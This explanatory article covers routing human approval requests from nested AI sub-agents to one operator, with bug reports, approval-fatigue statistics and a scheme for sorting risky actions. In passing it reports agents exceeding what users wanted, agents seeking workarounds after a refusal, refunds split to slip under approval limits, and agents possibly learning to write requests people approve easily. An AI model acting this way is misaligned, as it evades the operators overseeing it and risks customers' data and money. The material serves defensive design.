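# Human approval in multi-agent AI systems: routing pauses from nested sub-agents to one operator

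## How an approval gate works, and what changes when agents start other agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing and taking actions. With human approval, the agent stops before a risky action, such as deleting a database or paying out money, and a person decides whether to allow the action. This is fairly simple to build for one agent and one person, and several agent frameworks include it. It becomes harder when agents start other agents, because several of them can then be waiting for the same person at once.

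The word "agent" has had many meanings. Hannah Moran of Anthropic gave a short definition: "Agents are models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A tool is a function that the surrounding program offers to the model, such as reading a file, sending an email or canceling an order. The model cannot run a tool itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which names the tool and gives its arguments, such as `cancel_order` with order number 123. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, calls the surrounding program the harness.

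An approval gate is a rule that holds a given action after the model writes the tool call and before the harness runs it, while it has had no effect, until a person, the operator, has decided on it. Zhou and colleagues list three common patterns of human oversight: approval before execution, review after execution, and escalation triggers, which let the agent run alone until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation. Review after execution suits a draft that someone can still correct, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent, so an approval gate has to act beforehand.

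### One agent, one gate

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer-support agent whose tool for cancelling orders always needs approval. A user asks it to cancel order 123, and the model writes the matching tool call. The harness checks the call against its rules, finds that the tool needs approval, and records a pending request without running the function. The run stops, and the application receives the request and the run's saved state. The application shows the request to the operator and takes the answer. It then continues the same run from the saved state, without starting a new turn of the conversation.

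The agent's wait at the gate is called a pause, and the saved copy of its state is called a checkpoint. The checkpoint can be stored in a file or database, so the program can shut down and the operator can answer hours later.

The simplest approval rule names a tool and stops every call to it. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of an open-source agent framework, also describes rules that depend on the call's arguments. In one example, the agent can write freely inside its workspace directory but needs approval to write anywhere else. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for Python developers shows an email tool that needs approval only if the subject line contains the word "refund". Such a rule is easy to write, but it would let an email headed "Your money back" go out without approval.

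The operator receives little information. In OpenAI's Python kit, the pending request contains the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments. Each approval is tied to the ID of one call, so approving one refund does not approve the next. An ID that links an answer to a specific pause is called a request ID. The operator can also extend an approval to later calls to the same tool, which makes it a standing approval.

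LangChain distinguishes four answers (its own name for a reply is "respond"):

| Answer | What happens to the action | What the agent gets back | Typical use |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Approve | It runs as proposed | The tool's result | Send a drafted email as written |
| Edit | It runs with the operator's changes | The result of the changed action | Correct the recipient first |
| Reject | It does not run | Notice of the refusal, with any reason the operator gave | Refuse a deletion |
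| Reply | It does not run | The operator's words, in the place of a tool result | Answer a question that the agent asked |

Rejecting and replying affect the agent differently, though they can feel the same to the operator, who types a sentence either way while the tool stays idle. A reply is returned as the tool's result, and LangChain warns that the model may treat it as a success. If an operator replies "not before Monday" to a proposed deletion, the agent may continue as if the old data were gone. Replies therefore suit only tools whose whole purpose is to ask a person something. A rejection avoids this confusion because the model receives a default message that the tool did not run and that it should not try the same call again unless the user asks.

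Edits carry a smaller risk. If the operator changes the arguments heavily, the model may rethink its approach and call the tool again, so LangChain advises conservative changes.

Some gates offer only some of the four answers. OpenAI's kit lets the operator approve or reject, with an optional message on rejection. LangChain lets the developer restrict the answers for each tool, and one of its sample configurations allows only approval for an operation labelled critical. The operator can then approve the operation or leave the agent waiting, but cannot reject it.

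### Five assumptions behind the gate

The design works for a single agent because a single agent mostly meets five conditions without anyone having to arrange them.

1. Only one request is pending. An agent that has stopped cannot go on to ask for something else.
2. The operator has followed the conversation. "Cancel order 123?" is a sufficient question for someone who read the customer's complaint a minute ago.
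3. Nothing else changes during the wait. The only worker is standing still, so the approved action should meet the same files and balances that the agent saw when it proposed the action. Other people and programs can of course still change them, and a long wait gives them more time to do so.
4. The answer returns to whoever asked. With one agent there is nowhere else for it to go.
5. The order of requests is the order of work. The agent usually sees the result of one step before it proposes the next, and the operator meets the steps in that sequence.

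The first of these can be a problem even with a single agent, because a model may write several tool calls in one step. LangChain bundles the calls that need approval into one interruption and expects one decision per call, in the same order as the calls. If the application swaps two decisions, it can apply a refusal meant for an email to a file deletion. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for JavaScript developers describes a looser arrangement, in which the operator may answer some requests and leave others. The answered calls proceed, and the run pauses again for the rest.

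### From one agent to a tree

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. The usual reason to use one, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, is that a side task can flood the main conversation with logs and search results that nobody will need again. A sub-agent does that work in its own context (the text its model has in view) and returns only a summary. Another reason is speed. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a research product in which one agent plans the work and then starts others that search in parallel.

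Sub-agents can start other sub-agents. By default, Claude Code allows up to three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation and up to 20 running at once. The lead agent is the one at the top, which takes the operator's instructions. The agent tree is the lead agent and all the agents below it. A request's origin path is the chain of agents from the lead agent down to the agent that made the request.

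Separate contexts save space, but the operator loses the shared history that the second assumption relies on. An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent starts without the earlier conversation and works from a task message that its parent wrote. The operator may have seen nothing the sub-agent did before it stopped. OpenAI's *Subagents* points out that an approval request in Codex, the company's coding agent, can come from a thread the operator does not have open. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends starting with one agent where possible, partly because each needless split adds places where an approval can come up.

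Suppose a company is moving its customer database to a new storage provider. The operator gives the job to a lead agent, which starts three sub-agents: Data, Billing and Notices. Data starts two more, Backup and Cleanup. Four actions in this tree need approval.

| Request | Origin path | Proposed action | Must wait for |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| P1 | Lead agent, Data, Backup | Copy the customer records to the new storage provider | Nothing |
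| P2 | Lead agent, Data, Cleanup | Delete the old database | P1 |
| P3 | Lead agent, Notices | Email 8,200 customers that their old data is gone | P2 |
| P4 | Lead agent, Billing | Refund $12,400 | Nothing |

Each action has a reason for its gate. P1 hands personal records to another company, P2 destroys data, P3 sends thousands of people a statement that nobody can take back, and P4 spends money.

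The requests may not arrive in the order shown in the table. Notices only has to draft an email, so it may reach its gate within a minute, while Backup is still listing the records. If the operator approves P3 because it came first, 8,200 people will read that their old data is gone while it is still on the old server. Approving P2 too early is worse, because the database can be lost even if the operator approves P2 right after P1. Approving P1 only allows the copying to begin, and Cleanup has to wait until the copy is complete and someone has checked it.

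Agents also differ in what information they have about the order. Data started both Backup and Cleanup, so it may have the information that the copy precedes the deletion. The link from P2 to P3 runs between two branches, so neither Data nor Notices is likely to have information about it unless the lead agent included it in its task messages. The choice of what collects the pauses and presents them to the operator therefore matters. An approval broker is an ordinary program, without a language model, that collects pauses and returns answers. A supervising agent, usually the lead agent, uses a language model to collect pauses and can combine several into one consolidated request that the operator answers item by item.

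### Who waits when a sub-agent stops

Developers connect agents in three main ways, and the choice settles who else stands still when one of them reaches a gate.

Agent trees most commonly form when one agent calls another as a tool. The parent sends the sub-agent a task and waits for the result, and OpenAI describes the parent as keeping ownership of the final reply. When Backup stops at P1, Data waits for Backup and the lead agent waits for Data, so one unanswered request holds up every agent above it. In OpenAI's kit, the request appears on the outermost run. The operator answers it there, and the application resumes that whole run, which passes the answer to the nested agent. OpenAI also notes that approval can be needed both to start the sub-agent and to let it use its tools, so an operator who has approved starting Cleanup has not yet approved P2.

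Claude Code loosens this arrangement. A foreground sub-agent blocks the main conversation until it finishes, but a background one runs alongside it, and sub-agents that the lead agent starts run in the background by default. If Notices pauses for approval in the background, a prompt labelled with its name appears in the main session, Billing keeps working, and the operator can go on talking to the lead agent. In an interactive session, Data still cannot finish until it has the results of Backup and Cleanup, so a pause in either holds up the Data branch. Background work also weakens the third and fourth assumptions. Other agents keep changing things while the operator thinks, and an approval can cover more than the agent that asked for it, because Claude Code applies a session-long permission to the whole session. If the operator gave Backup that kind of permission to use a tool, Cleanup could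 use the tool as well.

In a handoff, the conversation moves to another agent. If the lead agent hands the customer's conversation to Billing, Billing writes the next response and the lead agent is no longer waiting for anything. If Billing then stops at P4, the conversation stops too, but no chain of parent agents is waiting for Billing. One agent is active at a time, and the five assumptions still largely hold. A handoff is a poor fit for the database move as a whole, because some agent needs to stay in charge and keep P1, P2 and P3 in sequence.

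The loosest of the three methods uses separate sessions that exchange messages. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental version in which a lead session starts teammates, each a full session with its own context and a mailbox file. A teammate at a gate waits alone because no other agent has an open function call that depends on it. Its permission prompt appears in the lead session, where the operator can answer it. Teammates can share a task list with dependencies, which could keep Notices from claiming the email task until the deletion is marked complete. Anthropic says teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as complete, which leaves dependent tasks blocked even though no request is pending. Teammates cannot start their own teammates, so Data would have to run Backup and Cleanup as ordinary sub-agents, and the tree would mix two of the three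 methods.

Agents can send each other information and instructions, but in Claude Code no message from an agent counts as the operator's approval of a pending request. Anthropic applies this rule to sub-agents, teammates and unconnected sessions. The lead agent can tell Backup what to do next, but it cannot approve Backup's pending request.

Sessions that the operator starts independently have no lead. Each keeps its own permissions and raises its own prompts, and the operator has to notice them. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a single screen that lists background sessions and marks those that need input. The other agents get less information. Under Anthropic's rules for messages between sessions, one session can request a single notice when another goes idle, meaning that it has finished a turn and has nothing left in its queue. A session stopped at a gate mid-turn does not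 seem to fit that definition. If Notices and Cleanup ran as independent sessions, Notices could wait to hear about the deletion until its subscription expired after 12 hours, while Cleanup waited for an operator who had not seen the prompt.

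## How approval fails when several sub-agents run at once

Developers have described many of these failures in public bug trackers and user forums. Some reports include a short script that reproduces the fault, and others are one user's account. They are evidence that a failure can happen, and often of why, but none includes data on how common it is.

### Requests that never reach the operator

All five assumptions depend on the operator seeing the request. A single agent runs directly under the application, so its pause goes straight there. In a tree, the application starts only the lead agent, so a sub-agent's pause has to pass through every agent in its origin path. The code that runs each parent has to recognize that a tool has stopped partway instead of returning a result.

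Strands Agents, an open-source framework from Amazon Web Services, lets a developer give one agent to another as a tool. One developer put an approval gate inside such a sub-agent, but the pause did not reach the parent agent until the developer stored extra state by hand. Strands has since fixed a related case in nested graphs, which are fixed arrangements of agents linked by their dependencies. From version 1.25.0, a pause in an inner graph also stops the outer graph, and the caller receives the request. The project's guide to pauses covers graphs and swarms (teams of collaborating agents) but not agents called as tools, so the original problem may remain.

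A missing approval request is worse when the parent agent carries on as if the action had happened. A user of Mastra, another open-source framework, set up an orchestrator with no tools of its own above a sub-agent whose tool needed approval. No approval request appeared, and the orchestrator acted as if the tool had run. If P2 disappeared like this during the database move, the lead agent would continue as if the old database were gone, and the operator would see only P3, the email announcing it.

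In *HELP*, Aman Zishan made a similar complaint about Mastra: its agent network did not wait for the user to confirm a workflow that a sub-agent had suspended. Zishan switched to sub-agents wrapped as tools, which mostly worked. Occasionally, though, a sub-agent tried to call the tool that wrapped it and failed, usually around the steps that needed a person. Mastra now documents an event that the network sends to the application when a sub-agent or tool needs approval, and a function for each answer. This seems to resolve both complaints, provided the developer has set up storage for the saved state.

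The *Changelog* for Sagents, an agent library for the Elixir language, records two more faults of this kind. Sub-agents had a tool for asking the user a question, but no one could answer it. A tool that paused inside a sub-agent could also crash the caller. Version 0.10.0 removes the question tool from sub-agents and makes the pause fail cleanly. A clean failure is easier to notice than a crash or an endless wait, but the operator still doesn't get the question.

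An approval request can also reach the screen and then vanish. Sagi Rabinovich (2026), in *Background subagent can get stuck when permission prompt disappears*, reported this bug in Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents. After a few switches between the main conversation and the sub-agent's, the Allow button disappeared. The sub-agent was still waiting, but the list of agents didn't show it. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. Version 3.17 marks blocked sub-agents in the list, but they were still working on the missing prompt in the sub-agent's own view. One workaround they offered was to let more commands run without approval, which keeps the sub-agent from getting stuck but removes some of the human checks.

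Rabinovich later reported that a command waiting for approval had run and finished without a click. The staff called this a separate and more serious problem. They asked for a new report that included the user's auto-run settings, which might explain it. No one in the thread established the cause.

### Several requests pending at once

Code that handles only one pending request can work when an application runs a single agent. In *Getting Multiple Interrupts at the same time from graph*, Keshav28291 describes building an email assistant on LangGraph, the LangChain library that runs agents as a graph of steps. The main graph had one pause, and a subgraph meant to run afterwards had another. Keshav28291 expected the program to stop at the first pause, but both came up together. A reply on LangChain's forum suggested that this was probably normal and asked for more of the code, so the cause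 is unknown. An application that read only the first item in the list of pauses would have missed the other request.

LangChain's release announcement *LangGraph v0.4* introduced a way to answer several pauses together. The application sends back a list that pairs each request ID with an answer. This works only if every pause has a different ID.

In LangGraph issue 6626, *interrupt() calls in parallel tools generate identical IDs, making multi-interrupt resume impossible*, AbhinaavRamesh used a script to show that parallel tool calls can produce pauses with the same ID. The script imitates a model that calls three tools in one step, to draw a circle, a square and a triangle. Each tool pauses for approval, and the program lists three pauses with the same ID. Because the answer list can hold only one entry per ID, it keeps only one of the three answers. One tool can continue, and the other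 two stay stuck without any error message.

LangGraph computed the ID by hashing the name of the place in the graph where the pause occurred, that is, by turning the name into a short code that is always the same for the same name. The three tools ran in the same place and so got the same code. LangGraph was already counting the pauses, but it left the count out of the calculation. AbhinaavRamesh proposed putting it in:

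- Old ID = hash(place)
- Proposed ID = hash(place, number of the pause)

The fault is more dangerous when the operator's answers differ. If the operator rejects the circle and then approves the triangle, a list built in that order keeps only the approval, under an ID that matches all three pauses. Agent trees can easily run into this because a parent may start three sub-agents at once by writing three tool calls in one step. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix in version 1.2.20 (November 5, 2026) that gives each pause its own ID.

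### An operator who has not followed the work

The operator may lack the information to answer a request, even when every request arrives with its own ID. Sub-agents work in separate contexts, and even a fork, which starts with a copy of the current conversation, returns only its final message to its parent, according to Anthropic.

For an approval, that message comes too late. A sub-agent writes it on finishing, and a sub-agent at a gate has not finished. When the request arrives, the parent may have nothing but the task it originally set. In the database move, the information that bears on P2 is then spread over the whole tree:

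| What the operator needs before answering P2 | Where it is when P2 arrives |
| :- | :- |
| Which database the command would delete | Cleanup |
| Whether other programs still use that database | Cleanup, if it checked |
| That the copy has to come first | Data, which started both jobs |
| Whether the copy is complete | Backup, until it finishes and reports to Data |
| That an email to 8,200 customers depends on the deletion | The lead agent |

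Cleanup has the details of its own step and the lead agent has the plan, but the operator may have seen neither. Cleanup can therefore write a request that agrees with everything in its context but still misleads the operator. For example, it might ask, "Delete the old customer database, which the company does not need after the move?" This matches the task message from Data, but the operator can't tell from it that the move hasn't happened yet.

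Refusals can get lost as well. Strands Agents clears a sub-agent's conversation between calls by default, although a developer can choose to keep it. If the operator rejects P2 because the copy is not ready, and Data later calls Cleanup again, Cleanup starts with no record of the refusal or its reason unless Data includes them in the new task message. The operator may then get the same request with no sign that it is a repeat, and may assume the copy is now done.

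### Changes during the wait

A pause stops the agent awaiting approval and sometimes its parents, while the rest of the tree keeps working. The rule in Strands Agents is that tools and graph agents that have not paused keep running alongside those that have. Most builders will want this, because otherwise one unanswered question would stop everything. But the situation may have changed by the time the operator approves the action.

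Suppose Backup has finished the copy and P2 has been waiting for an hour. During that hour, Billing corrects 40 customers' addresses in the old database, a small change that needs no approval. P2's text has not changed, but the deletion would now destroy the only record of the corrections. Cleanup's checkpoint does not help because it saves the agent's state, not the contents of the database. LangChain advises developers to reread outside data, such as prices or stock levels, after a long pause and before the action runs.

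The same request can also appear as pending in one place and not in another. In *Sub-agent approval buttons shown in 3 places*, Omry found that Cursor showed the same Allow button in the main conversation, in a status line above the input box, and in a pop-up view of the sub-agent's session. After Omry approved a command in the main conversation, the status line kept showing the button for some time. The pop-up sometimes did not show the waiting command at all. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and said the three displays do not always refresh together. They recommended the button in the main conversation as the most reliable, but announced no fix in the thread.

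Omry was concerned that leftover buttons invite double approvals. The harm a second click can do depends on what the button sends. If it sends the request ID of the finished pause, the harness can discard the second click. If it only approves whatever the sub-agent is waiting for, the second click could release the next command before the operator has read it. Releasebot lists a new strict mode in LangGraph 1.2.20 that refuses outdated answers, which addresses a similar risk in that system.

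### Answers that reach the wrong pause

After a pause, LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from its start and supplies the answer when the code reaches the pause. If a step contains several pauses, LangChain explains that the library matches answers to them by position, so the first answer goes to the first pause, the second to the second, and so on. This is reliable as long as the pauses occur in the same order every time, which parallel tools do not guarantee.

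jamesheavey, in *ToolNode doesn't collect all interrupts from parallel tool execution*, LangGraph issue 6624, used the same three shapes. On the first run the square reached its gate first, and LangGraph recorded only the square's pause. When jamesheavey answered it, all three tools ran again. This time the circle reached its gate first, took the answer meant for the square, and went ahead. The square's request was still pending afterwards. In an approval system, the same mix-up could let the answer to a refund release a deletion.

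Matching by position would explain why the circle got the answer. jamesheavey suspected that the two pauses went missing because the first pause to surface cancels the other tools or discards their pauses. Separate IDs may help with the matching, but Releasebot lists no fix for the missing pauses among the November 2026 releases. The report includes the full script, so a builder can run it against the installed version.

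One answer can also release two pauses in a row. In LangGraph issue 2870, *Resume value get reused when resuming parent graph which has subgraph* (chinazhangyujia, 2024), a parent graph called a subgraph with two steps, each with its own pause. The first answer correctly released the first step, but the second step then reused that answer and continued without stopping.

Another user repeated the test with extra pauses in the parent graph. Those worked normally, which placed the fault in the subgraph. A third user stepped through the code and found that LangGraph kept the answer after the first pause had used it, then delivered it to the next pause too. If Data were a subgraph with P1 and P2 as its steps, the operator's approval of the copy would also approve the deletion. The two actions would still run in the right order, so the only sign of the fault would be the missing request to approve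 the deletion.

The reporter was using version 0.2.60. NewReleases' *pypi langgraph 0.2.63* lists a fix for subgraphs that unexpectedly reuse an answer. This matches the report, so the bug is probably fixed, but the entry does not cite issue 2870.

A standing approval can fail by reaching too few agents. cc-safe-setup's *How to Fix Subagent Permission Issues in Claude Code* (2026), a page by the makers of an add-on for Claude Code, summarizes four reports from April 2026, numbered 51286 to 51289 in the project's tracker. After operators granted permissions in the main session, sub-agents asked for them again or failed without a message. The page attributes this to Claude Code keeping the permissions only in the parent session's memory, while each sub-agent started with a fresh set. Permissions written in the settings file did reach sub-agents, because they and the parent both read that file.

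Anthropic now documents that built-in sub-agents inherit the parent conversation's permissions. The behavior has probably changed since April, though cc-safe-setup doesn't list a fixed version.

OpenAI's Codex apparently had the opposite problem. An approval that the operator saved while answering one sub-agent did not carry over to the other agents. The code change *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default* makes it carry over. Wider sharing means fewer repeated questions, but it also gives agents permissions that the operator may have intended for only one of them, so a builder needs rules for which permissions pass down to sub-agents.

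### Requests in the wrong order

Software can deliver every request and every answer correctly and still present the requests in a harmful order. The four requests in the database move can arrive in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. P1 has to come before P2, and P2 before P3, while P4 can come at any point. Only one of the six ways to arrange P1, P2 and P3 is right, and P4 fits into four positions around it. That leaves four orders:

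- P4, P1, P2, P3
- P1, P4, P2, P3
- P1, P2, P4, P3
- P1, P2, P3, P4

An operator who approves each request as it arrives makes a mistake in the other 20 cases. In 12 of them, the operator approves deleting the database before approving the copy. In the remaining 8, the operator approves the copy before the deletion but approves the email too early.

The odds that a run will go well are probably worse than one in six, because the 24 orders are not equally likely. Agents with quick jobs reach their gates first, and in this tree the last step of the plan is the quickest to prepare.

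If the operator approves P3 first, they will then be under pressure to approve P1 and P2 to make the email true. If the copy fails, the company has to keep the old database, and the email stays false.

Suppose the operator approves P2 first. Cleanup deletes the old database while Backup is still waiting for approval, having listed the records but not copied them. When the operator approves P1 a minute later, there is nothing left to copy. The copy may fail with an error, or it may finish after transferring zero records, which could pass a careless check. If the operator then approves P3, the email will be accurate, but the company will have lost the data unless it has another backup.

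Even a good order is not enough if the operator approves P1 and P2 within seconds, because the copy may take an hour.

An operator who notices that P3 is early has no good answer, because none of the usual four means "later". If the operator rejects P3, Notices is normally told not to try again. If the operator replies instead, the model may treat the reply as a successful send. The remaining option is to leave P3 unanswered and remember to come back to it. In a tree where parents wait for their sub-agents, this can block the agents that have to act first, and agents can end up waiting on each other in a circle.

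A builder will usually meet the symptom before the cause:

| Failure | Symptom | Cause |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Lost request | The sub-agent never finishes, or its parent reports success for an action that did not run | An agent in the origin path does not pass the pause up |
| Vanished prompt | The sub-agent is waiting, but the operator has nothing to click | The display drops the prompt while the pause continues |
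| Shared request ID | The program lists several pauses but accepts only one answer | The program computes the ID from a location that parallel calls share |
| Lost context | The operator cannot tell why an action is needed, or gets a refused request again | Each agent has its own context and reports to its parent only at the end |
| Outdated approval | The approved action runs as written but does unexpected damage | Other agents changed the data during the wait |
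| Leftover button | An Allow button stays on screen after the operator has approved | Several displays of one request refresh separately |
| Misdirected answer | One tool goes ahead on an answer meant for another | Replay matches answers by position, and parallel tools change position |
| Reused answer | A second gate opens without a request | The program keeps an answer in storage after a pause has used it |
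| Repeated request for permission | Sub-agents ask for something the operator has already allowed | The program keeps the permission in one session's memory |
| Wrong order | A later step of the plan runs before an earlier one | Requests arrive when agents reach their gates, whatever the plan requires |

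## Deciding which requests should reach the operator

A system can deliver every request correctly and still fail because the operator approves dangerous ones. Recent evidence suggests that people often do this when most of the requests they see are harmless. The builder therefore has to decide which requests should go to the operator and how to handle the rest.

### What people catch

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second language model, instead of the operator, checks actions before they run. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most subscription plans in August 2026, after comparing the automatic check with human approval.

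A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, whether or not the tester approved it.

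The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. The study is stronger evidence of carelessness because people should have rejected every swapped prompt.

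Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. At the rates in the study, the results would be:

| Who can stop an action | Dangerous requests stopped, out of 10 |
| :- | :- |
| The operator alone | 1.4 |
| The automatic check alone | 8.9 |
| Either one, if their misses are independent | 9.0 |
| Either one, with the overlap found in the study | 9.0 |
| The operator, who sees only what the check blocks and can overrule it | 1.3 |

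If testers and auto mode miss dangerous requests independently, both miss about 0.095 of them (0.864 × 0.110), so together they stop 9.05 out of 10. In Anthropic's counts, testers refused only 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together stopped 943 of 1,053, or 8.96 out of 10. Testers would have caught about 16 of those commands if the misses were independent, so the commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch.

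The last row of the table matters most to builders. Adding a person helps slightly if either side can stop an action, but can undo most of the benefit if the person has the final say. An operator who sees only a few blocked actions, each with a reason, would probably do better than 1.3, though the study did not test that arrangement.

The study has other limits. The testers weren't risking their own code, and Anthropic sells the product that performed best. The study describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, and such commands may have been easier for the automatic check to catch. The danger of P2, the request to delete the old customer database, depends on whether the copy is complete, which the command's text doesn't show.

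Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test that was harder for the check, which let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. On 10,000 real tool calls, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, which would be about 4 of the 990 safe requests in the example. Anthropic has since strengthened the check. After one round of changes, its miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

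Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in users or tasks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

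Review that looks careful can also fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An operator's activity or confidence therefore doesn't prove that an approval gate works.

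### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage goes beyond tiredness in a single session. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

They argue that an operator who approves steps instead of doing the work loses track of the task. Over time, the operator also loses the skills needed to judge it and relies on surface signs, such as a fluent explanation. If developers then use approvals as a training signal, agents may learn to write requests that people approve easily.

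Some of these steps have better evidence than others. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports the claim about fatigue within a session. The claim about lasting loss of skill is based on research into other kinds of automation, studies of AI use in tasks such as essay writing, and developers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility.

They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorize one step of a plan already under way. Some usage data suggest that people do adapt. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be watching the overall direction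 instead of each step, though the data don't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

A builder can accept much of this argument and still use a few well-chosen approval gates. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need judgment, letting people review related actions together, and using software to check whatever needs no judgment. Anthropic's data offer some support, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, although they may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted a danger.

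Sending the operator fewer requests will not be enough, since testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Each remaining request also has to contain a question the operator can answer.

### What deployed systems stop for

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use, with data up to April 2026. Fifteen could pause for approval while the agent was working. They differed in what triggered the pause:

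| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Every action of one kind | Manus asks before each terminal command | Most requests are harmless |
| Leaving a sandbox, an enclosed area with limited access to files and networks | Codex | The developer has to draw the boundary correctly |
| A match with a list of dangerous patterns | Claude Code's blocklist | The same action can take another form |
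| A rule that the user wrote | Copilot CLI's options for allowing or denying a tool | The user has to foresee the case |
| A high estimate of risk | Cursor | The estimate can be wrong |
| Low confidence on the agent's part | Microsoft Agent Framework | A confident agent can be wrong |

The survey's most common remedy for fatigue was an "always allow" button, which reduces requests by permanently widening what the agent may do. A sandbox avoids that widening if its limits are right. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

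They conclude that people have to stay involved because only users fully know what they meant. They add that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Auto mode, which Anthropic has since made the default, comes much closer to doing so, because a model now decides many cases without a person.

Their point about intent still matters because most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about what the user had agreed to, which the user knows best. This suggests that an automatic check can handle danger visible in the command, and the operator can answer questions such as "Did you mean this database?" or "Is the company willing to spend this much?"

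Some companies already divide the work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack.

### Sorting the requests

A builder can sort each proposed action by three properties. Reversibility is whether someone could restore the earlier state, and how quickly. Reach is which people, data and systems outside the agent's own workspace the action affects. Cost is what the company would lose if the action turned out to be a mistake. The harness then applies four rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

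1. **Forbid** an action that no operator should be able to approve on the spot, such as sending passwords outside the company.
2. **Ask** the operator if the action is hard to reverse and either reaches outside the workspace or could cost more than a set limit.
3. **Allow** the action if it only reads data that the task needs, or if it is cheap, easy to reverse and confined to the workspace.
4. **Check automatically** in all other cases. If the check blocks the action, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the operator.

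The order matters because a broad permission would otherwise let an agent skip a question that the operator needs to answer. If the developer allowed all database commands and the harness applied that rule first, P2 would run without a request to the operator.

Amazon Web Services gives similar advice in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Its baseline lets agents read freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter conditions for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Requiring a reviewer for every low-risk change could bring back approval fatigue, so an automatic check seems better for those changes.

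AWS recommends that fixed rules, not a language model, make the final decision about risk, because hostile text in a web page or file could cause a model to rate an action as harmless. Claude Code applies fixed rules first and uses a model for what remains. It removes tool results from the requests it sends to the model, which keeps out most hostile text. Fixed rules also have gaps, as with the email rule that checked only for the word "refund", so a builder will usually need both rules and a model.

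Applied to the database move, the procedure gives these results:

| Action | Can someone reverse it? | Reach and cost | Decision |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| List the customer records | Nothing changes | Stays inside the task | Allow |
| Correct 40 customers' addresses | Yes, if the agent saves the old values | Live customer records, low cost | Check automatically |
| P1: Copy the records to the new provider | The company can delete the copy but can't take back the disclosure | Another company, high cost | Ask |
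| P2: Delete the old database | Only from a working copy | All customers, very high cost | Check the copy automatically, then ask |
| P3: Email 8,200 customers | No | Thousands of outsiders | Ask once the deletion is complete |
| P4: Refund $12,400 | Only if the recipient pays it back | Outside the company, $12,400 | Ask |
| Send the records to any other company | No | A company with no right to the data | Forbid |

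All four numbered requests still go to the operator, but many of the smaller actions around them no longer do. For P2, an ordinary program can compare the two databases record by record, which no operator could do by reading a prompt, and hold the request back until they match. The operator then only has to decide whether the company is ready to lose the original database.

If the company requires approval only for single refunds above $500, an agent could still pay out the same $12,400 in 25 refunds of $496 without asking the operator. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses cases like this, in which each step is permissible but the combined result is not. In an agent tree, the harness has to add up refunds across all agents, because several sub-agents could each stay under a limit that their combined refunds exceed.

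A blocked agent may also reach the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal. If a rule stops Cleanup from deleting the database, Cleanup might empty its tables instead. The rule should therefore cover any command that would destroy the data.

### What a sub-agent inherits

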